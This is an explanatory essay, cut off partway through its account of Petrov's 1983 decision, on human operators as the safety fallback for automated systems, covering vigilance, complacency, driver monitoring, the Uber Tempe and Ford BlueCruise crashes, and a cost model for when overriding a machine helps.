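# Human operators as the final safety judge of autonomous systems

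## What a human fallback is and what it must be able to do

A human fallback is a person who has to act when an autonomous system fails or reaches its limits. Examples include the driver of a car that steers itself along a motorway, the pilot of an airliner on autopilot, the technician in the control room of a chemical plant, and the office worker who approves what a software agent is about to do. The general term is operator, whether the person works on board or remotely.

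Designers keep an operator because they don't know how to automate some of the work and because automating other parts would cost more than it is worth. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants, added that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Whatever the reason, the strength of a safety claim that relies on an operator is limited by how likely the operator is to do the job successfully.

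### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, a term that Thomas Sheridan of MIT made standard. In Sheridan's account, a computer runs the control loop by itself, reading the sensors, selecting an action and moving the machinery. The operator stays outside that loop, sets the goals, programs the computer, watches the result, steps in when something goes wrong and learns from what happened. On a ship, for example, a supervisor gives the autopilot a heading and checks on it now and then instead of turning the wheel.

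How much the operator has to do varies. Under approval, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator to agree. Under watching, the machine acts by itself and the operator can stop or correct it. An operator on call may do something else until an alert sounds. In debates on autonomous weapons, approval is called "human in the loop" and watching with a veto is called "human on the loop". Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 ten-step scale of automation includes a step where the computer acts only if the person agrees, followed by one where it acts unless the person objects in the time allowed.

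In practice, the roles differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If an approver falls asleep, the work stops, which is usually safe, so the danger is careless approval. If a watcher falls asleep, the machine's errors go uncorrected. An on-call operator is allowed to doze, but safety then depends on the machine detecting its own problems early enough. People who give remote assistance to driverless vehicles often work on call in this way, and AVSC (2026), an industry consortium, has published guidance on training them.

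### Who is the fallback in a car

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which the industry calls J3016, provides the common vocabulary for road vehicles. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself wherever a human could). The fallback task passes from the human to the system between Levels 2 and 4.

At Level 2, the car supports both steering and speed, while the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on certain motorways, but the driver is still driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a glossary for the public, defines a driver as anyone who is supposed to pay attention. A Level 2 system can fail without warning, so the driver has to notice the failure unaided. This is also the role most people will encounter.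 Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* cites a ministry figure of 70.5% for the penetration of Level 2 systems in Chinese passenger vehicles.

At Level 3, the car does all of the driving under defined conditions, and a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a feature that drives in slow, dense traffic on a divided highway and alerts the driver to resume when traffic clears. J3016 calls this person a fallback-ready user, which FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) explains as someone who is qualified and able to drive and is receptive to the car's requests and to obvious failures.

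Detecting objects is the Level 3 system's job alone as long as it has no fault, according to Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on vehicle safety, though many people believe the user should also spot a pedestrian the car has missed. The user deals with breakdowns and with requests to take over. After such a request, a UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally allows at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. Level 3 has not sold well. Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the first to win approval for it in Europe, have suspended its development for now because of cost and weak demand, according to newmoney's *Η κούρσα για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση στρέφεται στα συστήματα Επιπέδου 2*, a report in the Greek business press.

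Within the area or conditions it is built for, a Level 4 car does not need a human to drive in order to reduce the risk. A robotaxi with an empty front seat is an everyday example. If a sensor fails, the car has to get itself to safety, and the passenger in the back has no duties.

These levels describe who is supposed to do what. SAE states that "role" means the expected role, and that a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. It also states that J3016 is not a safety standard. A car can therefore meet the description of Level 2 or Level 3 even if the person in the seat has no realistic chance of catching its failures.

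The driver or the car must reach a safe state called the minimal risk condition. Its purpose, according to J3016 as quoted in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), is to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, adds that the vehicle is stable and stopped.

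Where the car stops also matters. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) considered a car that halts in a live traffic lane. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could do better. If a deer smashes the sensors, the car may halt in its lane because it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. That stop may be the best the damaged system can manage, but a working one would have reached the shoulder. The Center is right to count this as a failure, because if any stop were enough, every car that brakes to a standstill when its driver fails to respond would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist.

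Some machines, unlike cars, cannot simply pull over and stop. Bainbridge pointed out that an aircraft in the air must be kept stable because nobody can just shut it down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, makes the same point about a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. In such cases the human fallback has to keep controlling the machine, which is much more demanding than pulling a car over.

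### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge describes a designer who sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to remove them. The designer automates every task he can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard or too odd to specify. Little thought may have gone into supporting the operator in this work. The most notable of these tasks are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

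Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can change a setting with a few actions and bring the process smoothly to its new level, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge wrote that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a novice again, unable to easily tell whether a bad reading comes from the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Yet the operator has to take over when something is wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual.

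Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over at once has no time to do this and decides on very little information.

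The operator must also monitor the system. Bainbridge cited laboratory work from 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Companies use computers for these decisions because computers make them faster and with more data than a person can, so the operator cannot check the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

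She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training. She also listed remedies: a short period of manual control in every shift, simulator practice, automation that fails obviously instead of hiding a slow drift, and automatic shutdown where stopping costs little. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought the response must be automatic, with no human fallback. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

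Bainbridge combined findings from process control, aviation and the psychology of attention without running an experiment, and not every step of her argument applies equally well to other fields. A commuter who drives by hand most days has lost less skill than a plant operator who has watched screens for five years, though the commuter's attention may wander just as much. Her remedies are also open to doubt. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) treat an irony as a solution that makes its problem bigger, and they find such ironies in training, procedures and design, the standard tools of human factors.

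### Endsley's automation conundrum

After reviewing some four decades of research in *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) concluded that as designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. She called this the automation conundrum. A Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summary, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), lists the causes as complacency when nothing goes wrong, too much trust in the automation and boredom, all of which get worse as the automation improves.

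Suppose, hypothetically, that a machine fails on one trip in 1,000 and the operator catches 90% of the failures, so one trip in 10,000 ends badly. Engineers then halve the failure rate to one trip in 2,000, but the operator, now used to fewer failures, catches only 70% of them. The rate of bad endings rises to 1.5 in 10,000. If the operator had caught 80%, the rate would have stayed the same. Engineers therefore can't assume that the operator's old success rate will hold for the new machine. But Endsley gave only the direction of this effect, with no general figure for its size, so the conundrum does not prove that better automation makes a system more dangerous.

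### Four conditions that multiply

A human fallback works only if four things happen. The operator must notice that something is wrong, judge it correctly, which includes telling a real failure from odd but harmless behaviour, and act before harm becomes unavoidable. The control they use must also take effect, which means the brake still works and neither the software nor the organisation blocks the decision. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives nearly the same list for robotics and warns that human intervention protects little when detection comes too late or when operators lack information, time or authority.

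Because all four must succeed, their probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, the fallback works with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

An operator who succeeds at each of the four steps 90% of the time still mishandles about one system failure in three. A perfect alarm that raised noticing to 100% would increase the overall success rate only to 73%. For the fallback to work nine times in ten, each step would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

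Even 66% is probably optimistic, because it holds only if each step goes as well in an emergency as it does when tested on its own. Strictly, the second factor should be the chance that the operator judges correctly given that they have noticed, and each later factor should likewise be conditional on the steps before it. The steps affect each other because they share the same limited time. Suppose that harm is eight seconds away and the operator takes six seconds to notice. Noticing counts as a success, but only two seconds are left for judging and acting, so the 90% figures for those steps no longer apply.

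A less obvious problem is that a single cause can impair several steps at once. Fatigue or lost practice can do this, and low sun can blind the camera and the driver together. If four cases in five are easy, with each step succeeding 98% of the time, and one in five is hard, with each step succeeding 58% of the time, every step still averages 90%. The fallback then works in 76% of all cases, more often than if the steps failed independently, but in only 11% of the hard ones. If Bainbridge was right that automation takes the easy work and leaves the hard cases to the operator, 11% is the more relevant figure.

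### Trust, misuse and disuse

How closely an operator watches depends partly on trust. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People's behaviour can differ from this attitude. A tired driver, for example, may switch on a lane-keeping system that he does not much trust. Research on alarms distinguishes reliance, which is holding back when the system is silent, from compliance, which is acting when it warns. A pilot who stops scanning the sky because no traffic warning has sounded is relying on the system, and one who climbs when the warning sounds is complying with it.

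Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), had already named the ways this goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation so much that the operator stops checking it or adopts its answer without thought. Disuse is ignoring, disabling or refusing automation that would have improved the outcome, and they attributed much of it to false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which would include leaving operators the leftover tasks in Bainbridge's plants.

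Lee and See linked misuse to trust that exceeds what the system can do, and disuse to trust that falls short of it. Calibrated trust matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. So nobody can identify misuse or disuse from the operator's behaviour without knowing how good the machine is. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She explained this in terms of skill. Operators who stay in practice know that they can take over, while a job that consists only of monitoring is boring but carries responsibility, and gives them no chance to practise. The switching looks like disuse, but she did not record whether the plant ran better or worse under manual control.

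## Noticing that the machine is failing

Many failures give the operator no sign. A car that has not detected a stopped vehicle ahead keeps its lane and speed as it did a minute earlier. So the driver has to watch the road as closely as if they were steering, even though on almost every trip the watching makes no difference.

### The decline of vigilance

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed contacts late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and reported the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second. The pointer made a double step twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, and participants had to press a key each time.

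The double steps were easy to see, but participants missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour of the two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching comes from Mackworth's work. Most of the decline came early, so shortening the shift has limited benefit.

Rare events are also harder to notice, even during a short watch. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) cites two laboratory studies. In one, half of the short driving clips contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed to see a clip for about a quarter of a second to reach 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed just under half a second. In the other, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and viewers missed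 57% of the hazards, including sudden and obvious ones. The studies differ in design, so the gap between their figures is only a rough guide to the effect of rarity. But a car parked in the lane of a clear motorway at night is rarer than the hazards in either study, appearing in far fewer than 1% of a driver's glances.

### Complacency

Unlike Mackworth's participants, most operators have other work to do, and it takes their attention away from a machine that seems to be working. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers who were not pilots kept a simulated aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel, while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the volunteer had to catch it.

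The automation caught 87.5% of the faults throughout for some volunteers and 56.25% for others. For a third group, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers whose automation kept a constant rate caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose automation switched rates caught about four in five. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether or not its rate was constant.

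Complacency in this experiment depended on people having something else to do and on the automation behaving consistently. Because the experiment mainly compared steady automation with changing automation, it does not by itself show that people monitor a more reliable machine less well. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) varied reliability within a high range and did find that monitoring got worse as the automation became more reliable, which fits Endsley's conundrum.

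Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed fault does not prove an operator was complacent, because someone with several displays to watch cannot look at all of them at once. If a fault shows for two seconds and the operator sensibly checks that gauge every ten seconds, they will miss the fault four times out of five. To call an operator complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how often they should have looked and evidence that they looked less often than that.

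The objection applies well to a control room with forty gauges but less well to a car, where the standard is for the driver to watch the road continually, apart from brief glances at mirrors and instruments. Cameras inside recent cars also record where the driver is looking, so investigators can compare the driver's behaviour with that standard instead of inferring the behaviour from the crash.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

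On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cabin video.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
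|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and labelled her a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched her label between "other" and "vehicle" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second hold on braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
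| 0.2 | Ended the hold, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Steered left |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator touched the wheel, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had detected Herzberg in good time but did not correctly predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it treated her as a stationary object, or as a vehicle or bicycle that would continue along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road.

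Uber deliberately programmed the software to wait one second before braking when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake at up to 7 metres per second squared only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. A rough calculation suggests that braking at this limit from 1.2 seconds before impact, instead of waiting, could have slowed the car to below 20 mph, if the brakes had taken full effect at once.

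Uber planned for the operator to recognise the hazard and take over in these situations, but the car gave no alert when the hold began. The same operator had responded to a warning earlier in the trip, taking control three seconds after the system told her it was disengaging. But the software did not identify the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate alert would have left her less than half that time, and only someone already watching the road could have helped.

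The operator of the Uber car was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes or so she looked there 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. Her longest look down, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Looking away for that long was complacency by Moray and Inagaki's test, because no sensible schedule for checking a road at 45 mph includes a gap of 26 seconds.

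The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that people who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate what those involved could have foreseen. That caution applies to the video, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that a person could see considerably more than the camera recorded.

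#### What Uber had left out

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, while other companies such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). A tablet had made the job simpler, but the remaining operator now had to watch both the road and the system, with no colleague beside her who would have seen the phone. Uber could check operators' behavior by reviewing the cabin video, but it rarely did. The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

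Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems active, using 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably a best case, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and Volvo was testing its own product. Still, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, well before Uber's software recognised an emergency.

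The NTSB listed the operator's failure to monitor the road first in its probable cause, as Appicharla reproduces it. Its contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber could have changed most of these things before the trip, which matters more than their order. It later changed several, putting a second operator back in the car, monitoring operators' attention in real time, restoring Volvo's safety systems during automated driving and stopping its software from discarding tracking history. Fortune reported that Uber told investigators the new software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

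### How a driver monitoring system works

A company testing a few dozen cars can put a second person in each one, but a carmaker selling hands-free driving to the public can't, so it uses a driver monitoring system. The NTSB report documents one example well, Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise.

In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, a camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. The software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen, a side window or the footwell, and counts only looks at the windscreen as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the software classes the driver as distracted.

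What happens next depends on where the driver is looking:

- A driver looking at the instrument panel gets a message there, and a chime follows three seconds later if they do not look up.
- A driver looking anywhere else gets the message and the chime together.
- If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel.
- Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane lines.

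At 75 mph, a car covers about 550 feet in the five seconds before the first alert. The more serious weakness was that a 0.2-second look at the windscreen reset the timer to zero. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole journey, watching the road 4% of the time without ever getting an alert.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode drove into stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart. In both crashes, the NTSB found that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away before impact.

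#### San Antonio

On 24 February, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford driver had a clear line of sight for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. A driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time.

The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The monitoring system alerted him 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the final five seconds he looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, with brief looks at the road in between, the last of which lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB report puts his total time looking ahead at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second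 in another.

During those five seconds, the monitoring system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. This followed its rule, because no single glance away had lasted five seconds. A simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens (2007) suggests why the rule was too generous. Drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard, and they crashed more often. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

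He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He also told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The camera record contradicts this, though he may have believed it. Looking up every second or two can feel like watching, especially when the car never drifts and each look confirms that nothing has changed.

#### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45 mph, and the drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died.

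This time, the monitoring system recorded with high confidence that the driver's eyes were on the windscreen for the entire five seconds. A photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object above the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators never obtained the phone, so they could not check whether she was using it for something else. If she was looking at the phone, the system could not have distinguished this from watching the road, because both were in the same direction.

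She had also been drinking. The agency estimated from a hospital blood test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, when the legal limit was 0.08. A later test found THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but nobody had recorded when the sample was taken, and in a frequent user the same level can persist long after the effects wear off. Ford had not designed the system to detect impairment or drowsiness. A separate drowsiness feature relies on variations in steering, so it is useless when the car steers itself.

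The driver may also have had less warning than the driver in San Antonio. At 71 mph, the curve and crest of the road limited her clear view of the stopped vehicles to about five seconds at most. A car ahead, which swerved around them shortly before she reached them, may have blocked part of that view. At the posted limit, she would have had nearly eight seconds. BlueCruise allowed the higher speed because its active speed limiting was optional, and even with it on, drivers could set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

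Alcohol was a factor in San Antonio too, but there the Honda's driver was impaired. His blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped in the lane. Police saw no sign of intoxication in the Ford driver, though nobody tested his blood.

#### Why the cars did not brake

Ford told the NTSB that it had designed the cruise control not to slow, at speeds above 65 mph, for vehicles the sensors had never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and unnecessary sudden braking can endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but only when the camera and radar together give high confidence. Ford said it would not expect current systems, its own or its competitors', to reach that confidence in conditions like these. In the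 Philadelphia crash, the combined sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale where braking requires five.

False detections are a real engineering problem, and Ford said its approach to them was consistent with the rest of the industry. But Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the driver was the main protection against a stopped car, and the owner's manual did not say that the cruise control would ignore stopped cars at those speeds. Uber had made a similar choice in Tempe when it suppressed braking to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator to handle the emergency without alerting her that it had begun.

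#### How much the crashes prove

The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation for both drivers' inattention. This is plausible, since the San Antonio driver had owned his car since it was new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood the system. Yet people also read screens and use phones in cars they steer themselves, and crashes involving alcohol-impaired driving killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023. Two crashes without a comparison group cannot show how often either driver would have looked away in an ordinary car.

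The national record does not provide the comparison either. US rules require carmakers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, and Ford reported 35 between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven, and the count is probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators.

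### Whether alerts and lockouts improve attention

A driver who looks back at the road after an alert may still not be paying attention. In Philadelphia, the system sounded an alert 26 seconds before the crash and recorded the driver's eyes on the road three seconds later. In San Antonio, the driver must have looked up after the first alert, because the system did not move on to stronger warnings, but it alerted him again 21 seconds later. Each alert worked as designed, yet neither driver saw the stopped car in time. These cases cannot show how many crashes the alerts prevented, because crash reports do not include drivers who looked up in time.

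Drivers also learn how the alerts work. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. As they gained experience, they let fewer warnings escalate, but they also took their hands off the wheel sooner after a warning stopped. So a drop in serious warnings can mean that drivers are paying more attention, or only that they have learned how much inattention the system allows.

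A lockout takes the feature away from a driver who keeps ignoring warnings, which gives the driver a reason to change their behaviour. But it relies on the same measurements as the alerts. A lockout that required the final stage of warning would not have affected either Ford driver, because every recorded alert stopped at the first chime. A lockout that counted repeated alerts might have caught the San Antonio driver, but would probably have missed the Philadelphia driver, who had only one recorded alert and whose eyes seemed to be on the road.

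The investigators therefore concentrated on what the system measures. In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its monitoring detect many short distractions that add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in front of the road, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to require the same of every new Level 2 car and to make these cars record the data needed to investigate crashes. It also asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict speeding more tightly. Drivers could switch that braking off and still use BlueCruise, although neither driver had done so.

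Distraction is easier to detect when the driver looks away from the road. If the San Antonio driver's system had totalled his time looking away over half a minute, it would have had strong evidence that he was distracted well before the crash. Distraction by a phone in front of the windscreen is harder to detect, and a driver who stares at an empty road while thinking about something else may show no sign the camera can detect. For alcohol, the NTSB repeated an earlier request that all new cars have technology that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving, since an alert is of little use to someone too drunk to respond.

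## Deciding whether to overrule the machine

An operator who notices something odd still has to decide whether the machine is wrong. A car that slows on an empty road may be reacting to a hazard the driver can't see, or to a shadow. The operator can err by leaving a failing machine alone or by overruling one that was right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on scientific research by people and AI together, lists both mistakes among the ways the partnership can go wrong. Investigators mostly see the first mistake, because a needless override usually ends in a delay that nobody looks into. But a needless override can also kill people, for instance if a pilot shuts down a healthy engine.

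### The override inequality

Whether an operator makes a system safer on average depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the machine is wrong in a given case.
- h is the chance that the operator effectively overrides the machine when it is wrong. It covers everything from noticing the failure to the control taking effect.
- f is the chance that the operator needlessly overrides the machine when it is right.
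- L is the harm of a failure that nobody catches.
- C is the harm of a needless override.

Without an operator, the expected harm per case is p·L. With an operator, it is p·(1 − h)·L for the failures that get through, plus (1 − p)·f·C for the needless overrides. The operator therefore lowers the expected harm only if

p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·C.

Suppose an operator catches 70% of failures (h = 0.7) and needlessly overrides 1% of correct decisions (f = 0.01), and that a needless override does a hundredth of the harm of a failure (C = L/100). If the machine fails once in 1,000 cases, a million cases contain 1,000 failures. The operator catches 700 of them, which prevents 700 L of harm, and makes 9,990 needless overrides, which cause about 100 L. Having the operator therefore reduces total harm by about 600 L.

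Engineers then cut the machine's failure rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 cases. In a million cases, the same operator now catches 70 failures but still makes 9,999 needless overrides, because the number of cases the machine gets right has barely changed. The catches prevent 70 L of losses, while the needless overrides cause 100 L. The operator breaks even when p/(1 − p) = f·C/(h·L), which is a failure rate of about 1 in 7,000.

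Improving the machine was still worthwhile because it cut total harm from about 400 L to 130 L per million cases. But without the operator, harm would have fallen to 100 L.

The operator must be more selective when the machine is better. If h stays the same, each tenfold improvement in the machine requires the operator to cut needless overrides to about a tenth to remain useful. In practice h would probably fall too, because an operator who waits for stronger evidence also misses more real failures. The table compares the eager operator from the example with a selective one who catches only 40% of failures but needlessly overrides 0.1% of correct decisions.

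| Machine fails | Operator | Failures caught per million cases | Needless overrides per million cases | Effect on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Eager | 700 | 9,990 | 600 L less |
| 1 in 1,000 | Selective | 400 | 999 | 390 L less |
| 1 in 10,000 | Eager | 70 | 9,999 | 30 L more |
| 1 in 10,000 | Selective | 40 | 1,000 | 30 L less |

An operator who readily overrules the machine is the better choice when the machine is worse, but a more selective operator is preferable when it is better. If a company improves its software without changing its operators' instructions, their interventions may therefore start to do more harm than good.

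The result depends heavily on C. If a needless override only slows a car briefly and does a thousandth of the harm of a failure, the eager operator helps as long as the machine fails more than about once in 70,000 cases. If a needless override does as much harm as a failure, the operator helps only when the machine fails more than about once in 70 cases.

#### What the inequality omits

L is an average, so rare catastrophes can dominate it. If one failure in 100 did 1,000 times the usual harm, the average harm per failure would be about 11 L, and the eager operator would again be worth having at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. However, nobody has good figures for catastrophes that have not happened yet. The calculation also assumes that the operator catches catastrophic failures as often as ordinary ones, which is doubtful if the catastrophic failures are also the most unusual.

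The failure rate p also changes with conditions. A car might fail once in 100,000 trips on dry roads and once in 100 in snow. A driver who takes over only in snow could then help a great deal, even though the average failure rate suggests leaving the car alone. A software update can change p overnight, while the operator's habits were formed on the old version. Endsley's conundrum also implies that h may fall as p falls.

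The inequality also covers only two options, accepting and overriding. Operators can sometimes wait or check instead, which can be the best option if the evidence is about to improve.

#### Whether people decide this way

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) scored drivers' decisions with a similar sum. They asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from following or rejecting a car's suggestions about choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. They weighted these ratings by the chance that the car was right or wrong, and compared the best available score with the scores of drivers in a simulator.

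Drivers who had more than 3.5 seconds came close to the best score. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding the other car whatever the system suggested. The scores measure how consistent drivers' choices were with their own beliefs about the stakes, so a driver who misjudges the danger can still score well. The system also told drivers how accurate it was, which real operators seldom know.

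### Why independent information matters

An operator who sees only the machine's own output may have no way to tell its errors from its correct decisions. Such an operator overrides both equally often, so h equals f and the inequality reduces to p·L > (1 − p)·C. If C is a hundredth of L, this holds only when the machine is wrong more than once in 101 cases, and the operator should then override it every time. If the machine is wrong less often than that, uninformed overrides do more harm than good on average, however rarely the operator makes them.

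To raise h above f, the operator needs evidence that does not go wrong at the same time as the machine's. A driver can get such evidence by looking through the windscreen, for example. A second display that uses the same faulty sensor adds nothing, though its agreement may be reassuring. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* raises a similar concern that AI research partners may give a scientist little independent information.

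Independent evidence does not have to come from another instrument, as a Soviet officer's decision in 1983 shows.

#### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet early-warning system, which used satellites to detect American missile launches. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the words for "launch" and "missile strike". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts that the system soon reported five missiles and gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

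In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov described his task as deciding how reliable the computer's information was. He had several reasons to doubt it. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and the five missiles the computer reported could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar, which he trusted more, showed nothing.

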